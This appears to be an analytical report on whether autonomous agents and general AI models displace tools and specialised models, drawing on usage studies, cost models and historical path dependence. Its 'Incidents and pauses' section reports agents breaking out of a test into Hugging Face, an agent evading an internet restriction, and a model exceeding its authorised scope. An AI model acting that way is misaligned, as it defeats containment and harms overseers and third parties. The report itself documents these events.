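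Bengio and colleagues describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to affect the world. They want to keep the intelligence and remove as much of the other two as possible. Their system would output only probabilities, keep no memories between questions, and receive no reward for what happened after it answered. To prevent self-fulfilling predictions, its developers would ask about a world in which nobody acts on its answer. They also argue that each question has only one correct probability given the data and the initial weights. A perfectly trained system would therefore be unable to adjust its answers to serve a hidden goal, and more computing power should bring a real system closer to that ideal.

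A real network will only approximate the correct probabilities, and nobody knows in advance whether its errors will be harmless. Users could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. The 2025 paper set out a research plan, not results from a finished system, and Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June of that year to pursue it. To show that the design works, LawZero's researchers would have to build a system that matches leading models on hard scientific questions, gives accurate probabilities, and stays free of goals as it grows. The system would also have to be affordable to compete commercially with agents.

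### Does steering need a close substitute?

Barnett and colleagues argue that societies can give up a technology only when something else does nearly the same job for nearly the same price. Governments could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectricity were available. They could not stop the spread of nuclear weapons in the same way, because nothing else was nearly as powerful. Barnett and colleagues explain the apparent exception of human cloning by arguing that any competitive advantage from it would take decades to appear. On their view, AI that fully replaces workers is like nuclear weapons, because a country that goes without it will soon fall far behind.

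The subsidy needed to make a firm choose an augmenting tool over an agent depends on how much more the agent earns. If the tool earns the firm $90 and the agent earns it $100, a subsidy of a little over $10 is enough. If the agent earns $1,000, hardly any government will pay the difference, and a firm that complies with a ban on agents will lose to foreign competitors.

Drago replies that renewable energy was not a close substitute for fossil fuels when governments began to support it, and became one through research and investment. He also complains that his opponents' rule is unfalsifiable, because whenever people manage to restrain a technology, his opponents can say it never offered a decisive advantage. This complaint is only partly fair, since people can estimate beforehand how much better a technology is than its alternatives, as they could with nuclear weapons. But Barnett and colleagues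 give no such estimate for AI agents compared with the best tools that developers could build if they tried.

Brynjolfsson argues instead that augmentation often creates more value than automation, so firms wouldn't have to give anything up. If he is right, modest changes in tax and training may be enough. He admits in a footnote that it can be hard in practice to tell a technology that complements workers from one that replaces them, so he prefers broad incentives to rules about particular products.

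Scientist AI could find buyers without replacing agents. A company that already runs agents might pay for it as a guardrail against expensive accidents, much as it pays for insurance. But a reliable guardrail would also make agents safer to use, which would give companies another reason to buy agents.

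## Evidence on whether autonomous agents displace tools

By 2026, people had bought and used enough agents to test the prediction that agents would outcompete tool AI in the market. Laboratories could build more agents, firms could buy more of them, and users could let them act more often without approval, but any of these could happen without the others.

Growth in agent use doesn't prove that agents are displacing tools. Suppose people use chatbots for 100 tasks a day and agents for 10, and a year later the figures are 150 and 100. The agents' share has risen from 9 to 40 per cent, but people also use tool AI more than before. Agents displace tools only where people switch to agents for work they used to do with tools.

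### What developers offer

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 agents that were on the market by the end of 2025. It started with 95 candidates and kept general-purpose products that people could use without programming and that were popular or came from a major developer. Twenty-four of the 30 came out or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025.

The Index rates autonomy by what the user still has to do. At level 1, the user directs the work and makes the decisions. The user is a collaborator at level 2, a consultant at level 3 and an approver at level 4. At level 5, the user only watches.

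| Kind of product | Number | Typical autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | Levels 1–3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | Levels 4–5 |
| Business workflow agents, during set-up | 13 | Levels 1–2 |
| Business workflow agents, once running | the same 13 | Levels 3–5 |

One product can cover much of this range. An ordinary chat is at level 1, but a "deep research" request in the same window can reach level 5. Developers also differ over when a person should step in. ChatGPT Agent prompts the user for approval before sensitive steps such as paying, while Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, gives users little chance to steer it until it has finished.

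The Index establishes that several large companies sell products that act for long stretches without approval. It can't show whether agents displace tools, because it includes only products capable of at least level 2. It also omits agents for a single field and agents that companies use only internally, and it relies on public documents rather than product tests. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* by Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), used different inclusion rules, so comparing the two lists wouldn't measure growth.

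### What firms use

Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey in which 62 per cent of 1,993 companies were at least experimenting with agents. That figure may include companies where only one team was trialling them.

Software offers better evidence because coding agents often leave traces in public projects. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues looked for these traces on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, in *Agentic Much?* (2026). Six months later, they found that adoption in new projects had more than doubled, according to *Agentic Very Much* (2026), a summary of their follow-up study. They think their method still misses many agents.

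Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributes 136.1 million public contributions to agents as of late August. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced 77 per cent of them, though Amplifying warns that it counts different agents' work in different units.

The clearest sign of displacement is that programmers are moving away from chat. Anthropic (2026) compared its chat website, Claude.ai, with its API, which other programs use to call the model. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18 per cent on Claude.ai and rose by 14 per cent in the API, where much of the traffic comes from Claude Code.

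Other occupations have moved much less toward agents than software engineering has. Software engineering accounts for almost half of the actions that agents take through Anthropic's API, and no other field accounts for more than a few per cent, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Programmers can test an agent's work automatically and undo a bad change, which nurses and lawyers often can't do, so programming may be a poor guide to other occupations.

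### How much autonomy users grant

Most of the detailed data on this question come from Anthropic, which sells the agents. Its staff decide what to measure, its model Claude classifies the conversations, and outsiders can't check the transcripts. The company gains if its agents look both popular and well supervised.

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, sorts conversations into five types. It counts two as automation. In "directive" use, the user hands over a task, and in a "feedback loop", the user hands over a task and then asks for adjustments. It counts the other three as augmentation, in which the user develops a piece of work with Claude, asks it to check something, or tries to learn.

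In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77 per cent of business use through the API was automation, compared with about 50 per cent of use on Claude.ai. According to *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a set of notes on the March edition, automation on Claude.ai fell from 45 per cent in November 2025 to 44 per cent in February 2026, while augmentation rose from 52 to 53 per cent. Anthropic says automation also fell sharply in the API. Some of that fall may be due to how use was measured, because Claude Code splits one job into many small requests and the classifier labels each separately. The June 2026 edition, still the latest in mid-November 2026, gives no overall split in its text.

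The Index's categories of automation and augmentation don't match the distinction between agents and tools. Someone who asks for a translation has used tool AI, but the Index counts the request as automation. When a programmer works through a problem with an agent, the Index may count that as augmentation. Even a large shift between the two categories would therefore be weak evidence of whether agents were displacing tools.

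The June edition has a more useful measure, Claude's rating from 1 to 5 of how much each user left it to decide (Anthropic 2026). The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, a product for general work that is more agent-like than chat. About two-thirds of the gap arose because users left more to Claude on the same kinds of task. For example, the median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds in chat and Cowork, but a single prompt in Claude Code. Among sessions that used Anthropic's Sonnet models, the gap was still 0.26 points. The program around a model therefore seems to affect how much people delegate, even when the model is the same.

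Users also grant more autonomy with practice. In the autonomy study, Anthropic found that newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. They had largely replaced advance approval with the kind of monitoring that Drexler recommends. Some of the change may simply reflect the time people take to change their settings, since Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default.

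Long unsupervised runs were rare. The median turn, from the user's instruction until Claude Code stopped, lasted about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to about 45 minutes in early January 2026. In the API, 73 per cent of actions appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for complex ones, where approving each step is least practical.

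Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looked at who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it, and each prompt set off about ten actions on average. Although users mostly set the goals, Claude Code chose most of the steps, which is enough to make it an agent. The study left out sessions that run without a person present, so it probably understates Claude Code's overall autonomy.

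### When output outruns review

If agents produce work faster than people can check it, a firm has to hire reviewers, slow the agents down or check less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one software company that faced this choice. In June 2025 its chief technology officer gave engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they completed, using AI. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

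| Measure | Early in the study | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that a person reviewed with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an automated reviewer checked | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level. He and colleagues prefer a more cautious estimate of 1.46 times for the effect of AI itself, because other things at the company changed in the same months. Developers' output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI and kept growing with use.

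The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end. People reviewed 89 of the first 100 and about 211 of the 310. The number they reviewed more than doubled, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

Two measures showed no large drop in quality. Developers reversed merged changes no more often than before, and the share of pull requests merged fell only slightly. The merge rate is weak evidence, though, because more lenient reviewers also approve more, and reversals can miss damage that builds up slowly. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) studied about 110,000 open-source pull requests and found that agent-written code needs more changes later than human-written code.

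The company had a financial reason to drop human review. By April it was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code, or about $19 for each pull request. For a reviewer who costs $100 an hour, $19 buys less than 12 minutes. The company gave its engineers unlimited AI budgets and had many new projects, where AI helped most, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry.

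In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied commits, which are saved changes to code, by more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Autocomplete raised commits by 40 per cent. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140 per cent, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180 per cent. But software releases rose by only about 30 per cent.

The step to full autonomy raised commits by only 17 per cent, from 240 to 280, compared with 71 per cent for the earlier increase from 140 to 240. Most of the measured increase therefore came before developers handed over whole tasks. However, autonomous agents were the newest of the three, and developers may need longer to learn how to use them.

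Demirer and colleagues explain the gap between commits and releases by the human work that remains. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 between AI and human effort, so neither easily replaces the other. If the two have equal weight, output *Y* depends on AI effort *A* and human effort *H* as follows:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

If AI effort and human effort both start at 1, and AI effort rises to 2.8 while human effort stays the same, output rises by 24 per cent. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26 per cent. But if the human contribution doubled as well, output would reach about 2.3 times its original level. The equal weights on AI and human effort are invented, but with any similar numbers, firms would have a strong reason to automate whatever their staff still do.

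Besides review, that work includes deciding what to build, finding out whether it works for customers, and selling it. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in new apps across four large marketplaces but no rise in total use. A firm that is held back by low demand for new apps gains very little by dismissing its reviewers.

Employees' limited attention also constrains Anthropic's own use of agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* adds that the agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person. This waiting matters less than the attention each agent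 needs, because idle software costs almost nothing and one employee can run several agents at once.

Some reviewers object to these changes. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of people who review AI-written pull requests, most respondents reported a heavier workload and low-effort submissions from newcomers. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. According to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*, one of these companies tried to double its expert reviewers' output with an automated approval process. The reviewers resisted, and management considered offering them gift cards.

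Developers are building products that need fewer approvals. Claude Code has an "auto mode", in which an automated check replaces repeated requests for permission. The programmer Simon Willison thinks this is safer, because people stop paying attention when asked to click "OK" every few steps. But he points out that, on the reported figures, the check would still have missed 11 per cent of the actions it should have stopped.

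### Incidents and pauses

Serious accidents could push developers back towards tools. From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, although OpenAI had supposedly isolated them from one another.

OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 3 September it began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Later that month, after an agent in training got around an internet restriction, OpenAI announced a wider pause that also covered tool use by its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised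 scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

The first pause seems only to have delayed Astra, since OpenAI released it within days of restarting its training run. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests but still works as an agent. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of pressure against autonomy, because OpenAI gave up a launch over how the model used its autonomy. However, more training or tighter containment could still make a release possible. None of these steps replaced an agent with a system that only makes proposals.

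These incidents also provide little evidence about buyers, because the agents were in tests and training, not working for customers. A bank that lost money through its own agent would have a more direct reason to go back to tools. Anthropic also didn't retreat from agents in its own research over the same months. Claude led less than 1 per cent of that work in February and 26 per cent in August, under human supervision, according to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*.

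### Legal pressure on autonomy

Courts can make autonomy expensive by holding firms responsible for what their AI systems do. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The compensation was a few hundred dollars, but the same reasoning would apply to an agent that issued refunds or signed contracts.

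A new European Union product liability directive covers products, including software, that go on sale after 9 December 2026. People harmed by defective software won't have to prove that the maker was careless. The directive protects private individuals, so a company harmed by an AI agent it uses will still depend mostly on its contract with the supplier.

Companies whose sites agents visit can also object to them. Staufer and colleagues report that Amazon threatened legal action because Comet didn't identify itself as an agent when it visited Amazon's site. Such disputes could determine which sites browser agents may use, even if their users and makers are content.

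The EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to make human oversight possible. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

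In most cases the Act doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so a firm can comply while using an agent that someone monitors and can stop. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they studied, and four had no documented stop option despite running on their own. The Act may therefore change the controls on agents more than their number. The delay also gives firms more than a year to build their work around agents before the rules apply.

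### Other explanations for agents' growth

Agents may be spreading for reasons largely unrelated to whether they are more useful than tools. For example, managers can order people to use them. He et al. mention that Coinbase dismissed engineers who wouldn't adopt AI tools. At the company they studied, however, output barely changed when the order came and rose when each developer started using AI, so the order may explain why developers tried AI but not why their output rose.

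Prices below cost are harder to rule out. A long autonomous run uses far more computing than a short answer, so a subsidy on computing would favour agents over tools. The company in the study by He and colleagues increased its spending on Claude Code about twentyfold in nine months, which suggests that it valued the results. But neither that study nor the one by Demirer and colleagues includes the sellers' costs. A better test would be whether firms keep using agents after a large price rise.

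Investors' enthusiasm also gives companies a reason to build agents, or to call existing products agents. Staufer and colleagues found more than twice as many papers mentioning AI agents in 2025 as in the previous five years combined. Their inclusion criteria exclude products that are agents only in name, but can't exclude agents that companies built mainly to impress investors. Usage figures are more convincing, especially when they come from researchers with no commercial interest in agents.

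Better models could have produced much of the growth as well. He and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of new models from the effect of practice, because both increased in the same months. Better models also improve tool AI, so they don't by themselves explain why people would switch to agents.

Finally, sellers have their own financial reason to prefer agents. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* cites Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a share sale, which reports that among business customers' users, the top 5 per cent of those who used Claude Code spent about 20 times as much as the average user who didn't. A company with customers like that will want to make agents the default in its products, even for people who would have been satisfied with a chatbot.

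## Evidence on whether general models displace specialised ones

The same language model can write software, translate a contract and answer a customer's complaint. Whether companies keep using one model for many jobs or build a separate model for each depends partly on how many jobs there are and how often each comes up.

### Where a general model breaks even

Suppose a general model costs 1,000 to build and 0.02 each time someone uses it. A specialised model costs 50 to build for each task and 0.01 per use. For *n* tasks with *u* uses each, the general model is cheaper when

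$$1000 + 0.02nu < 50n + 0.01nu, \quad\text{or}\quad n(50 - 0.01u) > 1000.$$

| Uses per task | The general model is cheaper beyond |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25 tasks |
| 4,000 | 100 tasks |
| 10,000 | No number of tasks |

At 1,000 uses per task, the general model saves 50 in building costs on each task but adds 10 in running costs. The net saving is 40 per task, so 25 tasks recover the upfront cost of 1,000. At 10,000 uses per task, the extra running cost is 100, so the general model loses a net 50 on each task and becomes a worse choice as tasks are added.

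Most firms rent a general model instead of building one. If its developer charges 0.03 per use to recover the 1,000, a firm with one task saves money by building a specialised model only if it expects to use the model more than 2,500 times.

These calculations assume that both models do equally good work. But learning one task may also improve a general model's performance on another, an effect called transfer. Practice at programming might help with mathematics, because both require long chains of exact steps. If transfer makes each of the general model's answers worth 0.015 more, its net cost per use falls to 0.005. At 10,000 uses per task, the general model is then the better choice for more than 10 tasks.

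### Programming contests

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a specialised system with the general model that followed it. To make the specialised system, o1-ioi, OpenAI gave its general model o1 extra reinforcement learning on programming and built a contest strategy around it. The system entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students.

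o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem. It ran them on test inputs, grouped the programs that gave identical outputs, ranked the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. The later model o3 wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation.

| System | Rating on CodeForces, a contest site | IOI 2024 score out of 600 |
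|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | Not given |
| o1-ioi with its contest strategy | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

The gold-medal threshold was about 360. CodeForces ratings work much like chess ratings, so o3's 510-point lead means it should finish ahead of o1-ioi about 19 times in 20.

o1-ioi and o3 faced the same olympiad problems and the same limit of 50 submissions. But OpenAI trained o3 with far more computation than o1 and on more recent data, and tested it after the contest, whereas o1-ioi competed live. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a general design from the effect of more training computation.

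Specialisation worked while the underlying model stayed the same. The extra training and the strategy together raised o1's rating by 541 points. Then o3 did better than the specialised o1 without using the strategy, partly because it had learned some of the same tactics in training. For instance, it would write a slow, simple program to check the answers of a fast, complicated one.

Other teams kept building contest strategies. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method of grouping and ranking to bring gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, to gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) returns to specialised training, with problems and rewards chosen for contests. These methods seem most useful to teams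 that don't have the strongest general model.

### Mathematics olympiads

Google DeepMind made a similar change between two editions of the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2024 it used AlphaProof, which searches for proofs in the formal language Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2, which handles geometry. According to its *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the two systems together scored 28 out of 42 points, one point short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.

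A year later, an advanced version of the general model Gemini scored 35. It read the problems in ordinary language and finished within the contest's 4.5-hour limit, as Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. The scoring scale was the same in both years, but the problems, the time allowed and the amount of human help differed.

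The two designs were also more similar than their names suggest. AlphaProof already contained a pre-trained language model, and Luong and Lockhart say Google gave Gemini extra training on theorem proving, a collection of good solutions, and general tips on olympiad problems. So Google moved the specialisation from the architecture into the training and instructions.

There is some evidence that the work carried over to other tasks. Two months later, an advanced version of the same model reached gold-medal level at a university programming contest. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, say that this result built directly on the mathematics one. Without a version that skipped the mathematics training to compare against, we can't tell how much that training contributed.

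The olympiad no longer distinguishes between the best systems. In July 2026, models from Huawei and the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu both scored 42 out of 42. An investor then reported the same score for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math, a start-up that specialises in mathematics, according to HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026). Jurnalul.ro's *Premieră mondială* (2026) adds that only Huawei's and Xiaohongshu's results were officially graded, while AI agents graded the other four.

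On longer proofs, general models often work with specialised software. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) describes a system in which a general model breaks a theorem into smaller goals, a specialised model with 7 billion weights proves them, and Lean checks the result. The November 2026 lecture *Calabi-Yau at 50* repeated news that Anthropic's Claude had finished formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in eleven days. This report is second-hand, but if it is correct, a general model can also do much of the proving, though Lean still checks the result.

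### Finance and the bitter lesson

In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion weights, on text that was about half financial. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues tested OpenAI's general model GPT-4 on several of the same benchmarks. On questions that required calculations from company reports, GPT-4 got about 76 per cent right, compared with 43 per cent for BloombergGPT. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out names in financial documents.

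Li and colleagues couldn't run BloombergGPT, so they used the scores Bloomberg had published. Because the prompts differed and GPT-4 was almost certainly trained with many times more computation, the comparison provides little evidence about whether training on financial text helps a model of a given size. But for a bank choosing a model in late 2023, GPT-4 was usually the better product.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that, in 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of a problem. He attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers who assume a fixed amount of computation add their own knowledge to get better results now, but simpler methods overtake theirs when much more computation becomes available. He gives the example of the chess program that beat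 the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching deeply, whereas most computer chess researchers had tried to encode human understanding of the game.

The lesson is about general *methods*, which can produce specialised systems, such as that chess program, which could only play chess. The lesson explains why o3 didn't need the hand-built strategy of o1-ioi, but it explains less well why one model should serve both banks and mathematicians. That also requires transfer between tasks, or enough tasks to spread the cost of building the model.

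A specialised system can be worth building even if a general model will overtake it, as long as it recovers its cost first. If specialisation costs 50 and earns an extra 10 a month, it pays for itself in five months. A company that expects a better general model in three months should wait, while one that expects to stay ahead for two years should specialise.

### Protein structures

Protein structure prediction is the clearest case where a specialised system has done well for years. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4 out of 100 in a blind test against structures that laboratories had measured. It compares a protein's amino acid sequence with related sequences and predicts where each atom lies. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, covers more kinds of molecules but still specialises in molecular structure.

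The break-even example helps explain why. AlphaFold's public database contains predictions for more than 200 million proteins, so even a small saving on each prediction would pay for a lot of development. The training data are also unusual. A model can learn about distances and angles between atoms from measured structures, but it could hardly learn them from ordinary text. A general model can run AlphaFold as a tool, so its users can get the predictions without developers building that ability into the model.

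### Small models inside agents

An agent may call a language model hundreds of times to finish one job, and many of those calls are repetitive. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak and colleagues (2025) argue that small models should handle most of these calls. They define a small model as one that runs fast enough to serve one user on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant most models with fewer than 10 billion weights.

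Belcak and colleagues' main argument for using small models in agents is cost. They estimate that a model with 7 billion weights is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. They also argue that an agent needs only a few of a large model's abilities, and that it often needs answers in one exact format, which a small model can learn. To switch, a company would record the agent's calls, remove private information, group similar requests, and train a small model on each group. They suggest that 10,000 to 100,000 examples are usually enough.

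"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" estimates that small models could handle about 60 per cent of the model calls in MetaGPT, 40 per cent in Open Operator and 70 per cent in Cradle, three agents whose code is public. The estimates are based on judgements about what each agent does and were not tested by replacing the models and measuring performance.

If a share *s* of calls moves to a model that is *r* times cheaper, and all calls used to cost the same, the new cost as a share of the old one is

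$$1 - s + \frac{s}{r}.$$

If small models handle 60 per cent of calls (*s* = 0.6) at a twentieth of the large model's cost per call (*r* = 20), the total cost falls to 43 per cent of its old level. Even if the small models were free, it would fall only to 40 per cent. The real saving is probably smaller, because the hard calls that stay with the large model tend to be longer.

The strongest objection is that a company's specialised model may sit idle most of the day, while a provider can keep a general model busy with requests from thousands of customers. If the specialised model's chips are busy only a tenth of the time, each use costs ten times as much, and a cost advantage of 10 to 30 times shrinks to between 1 and 3. Belcak and colleagues accept this objection as valid and say the answer depends on the case. They also concede that new agents mostly kept using large general models, which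 they blame on past investment, unsuitable benchmarks and lack of awareness. Belcak works at NVIDIA, which sells chips and develops several of the small models he and his colleagues praise.

*Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, a survey from later in 2025, similarly recommends using small models by default and large ones for the hardest requests, such as those that involve several steps of reasoning or a safety decision.

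Many small models come from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Belcak and colleagues cite a distilled model with 7 billion weights from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which they say outperforms GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In DeepSeek's own tests, it beat both by a wide margin on competition mathematics, but Claude was clearly better on graduate-level science questions. The distilled model retained the large model's skill at mathematics better than its breadth.

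Distilled models are in ordinary commercial use. Google, for example, has said it uses distillation to train its smaller Gemini 2.5 models, including Flash. But Flash is a general model that customers use for unrelated tasks. Its popularity shows that buyers want cheaper models, but not that they want specialised ones. Distilling a specialist model also requires a good general model, so cheaper specialists may increase demand for general models.

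### One agent or several

A company can also divide work among several agents that all run on general models. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked independently and a program joined their answers. In the second, a coordinator assigned the work and checked it. In the third, the agents debated one another. The fourth combined a coordinator with some direct discussion between agents.

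The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations. They gave every design the same tools and instructions and matched the computing budgets.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Change with the best team | Change with the worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
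| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| System administration and similar jobs | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The best team raised the success rate in financial analysis from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent, a relative increase of about 81 per cent. Across all tasks and designs, the average relative change was −0.3 per cent.

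Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because one can read the news about a company while another reads its official filings and a third studies its operations. In Minecraft, a player has to look up a recipe, move the materials and then make the object. The teams of agents divided these steps among their members, although the recipe took no time to find and every agent could already see the materials.

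Discussion also used up the token budget. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, while the most elaborate kind of team took 44. With an average budget of 4,800 tokens, the single agent had about 670 tokens per turn and the team had about 110. A customer willing to pay more could give the team a larger budget, so these results apply best where spending is limited.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. This threshold is a rough guide at best, since it is based on six sets of tasks, and office work is an exception. If the pattern holds, teams of agents will become less useful for any given task as models improve, though better models may also make it possible to attempt harder tasks where teams can help.

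The agents in the main experiments had different roles but not different training, so these results don't show how a team of true specialists would perform. In a small extra test on web research, teams that mixed different models did 12.6 percentage points worse on average than teams of only the stronger model when they had a coordinator, and 2 points better when they debated. This gives little support to the hope of Tomašev and colleagues that agents with complementary skills will achieve more together, but the models differed more in strength than in expertise.

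None of these tasks involved a user who answers questions and takes part in the work. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) examines that case and concludes that the burden of proof lies with those who want to use several agents.

### Which tasks favour which design

| Task | Design the evidence favours | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Many different jobs, each fairly rare | One general model | Good, mostly from costs |
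| Hard reasoning with answers a program can check | The newest general model, plus the checking program | Good for contests, thinner elsewhere |
| Very frequent predictions from unusual data | A specialised model | Good for proteins |
| Repetitive steps inside an agent | A small model, with a large one for hard cases | Plausible, but mostly estimates |
| Work that splits into independent parts | Several agents with a coordinator | One controlled study, strongest in finance |
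| Steps that depend closely on one another | A single agent | One controlled study |

A single product can combine several of these designs. A drug company's agent might use a general model to understand a scientist's request, AlphaFold to predict a structure, and a small model to fill in the laboratory's forms. General models have largely replaced specialised ones for handling users' requests, because those requests vary so much. They have less of an advantage in the steps behind the interface, where the same calculation may run millions of times and the user never sees which model ran it.

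## Path dependence in the history of technology

The evidence on agents and general models covers only a few years of one industry. Older technologies have longer records, but scholars disagree about how to interpret them. Some argue that accidents early in a technology's history determined which design everyone came to use. Others point out that inventors who never met repeatedly produced the same things. If the first group is right, a forecaster who knew exactly what AI buyers want could still fail to predict which kind of AI they will get.

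### How an early lead can decide a market

The standard model of path dependence comes from the economist Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the model, customers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for example because its makers learn from experience.

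Suppose half the customers get 10 from technology A and 4 from B, and the other half get 4 from A and 10 from B. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value for everyone who comes later. If $n_A$ people have adopted A and $n_B$ have adopted B, a customer who naturally prefers B will still choose A when

$$4 + n_A > 10 + n_B, \quad\text{or}\quad n_A - n_B > 6.$$

So once A is 7 adopters ahead, everyone picks A, and every sale increases its lead. B wins in the same way if it gets 7 ahead. Before that, customers choose their natural favourite, so the lead goes up or down by one at random, like a gambler's winnings from tossing a coin. If A leads by $x$, its chance of taking the market is

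$$\frac{x+7}{14}.$$

A's chance of winning is 50 per cent at the start, but it rises to 71 per cent if the first three customers all happen to prefer A. The contest lasts 49 customers on average. An observer who knew every customer's tastes, but not the order in which the customers would arrive, could only guess the winner.

The result depends on how much each adopter adds. If adoption added nothing, customers would keep choosing their favourites and each technology would end up with about half the market. If each adopter added 0.1, the decisive lead would be 61 and the contest would last 3,721 customers on average.

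Subsidies also become less effective as the lead grows. A customer who prefers B needs a subsidy of just over 1 to choose B when A leads by 7, but more than 14 when A leads by 20.

Chance matters this much only because the two groups of customers are the same size. If 60 per cent of customers preferred A, A would have a 94 per cent chance of winning, according to the formula in the online guide *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*.

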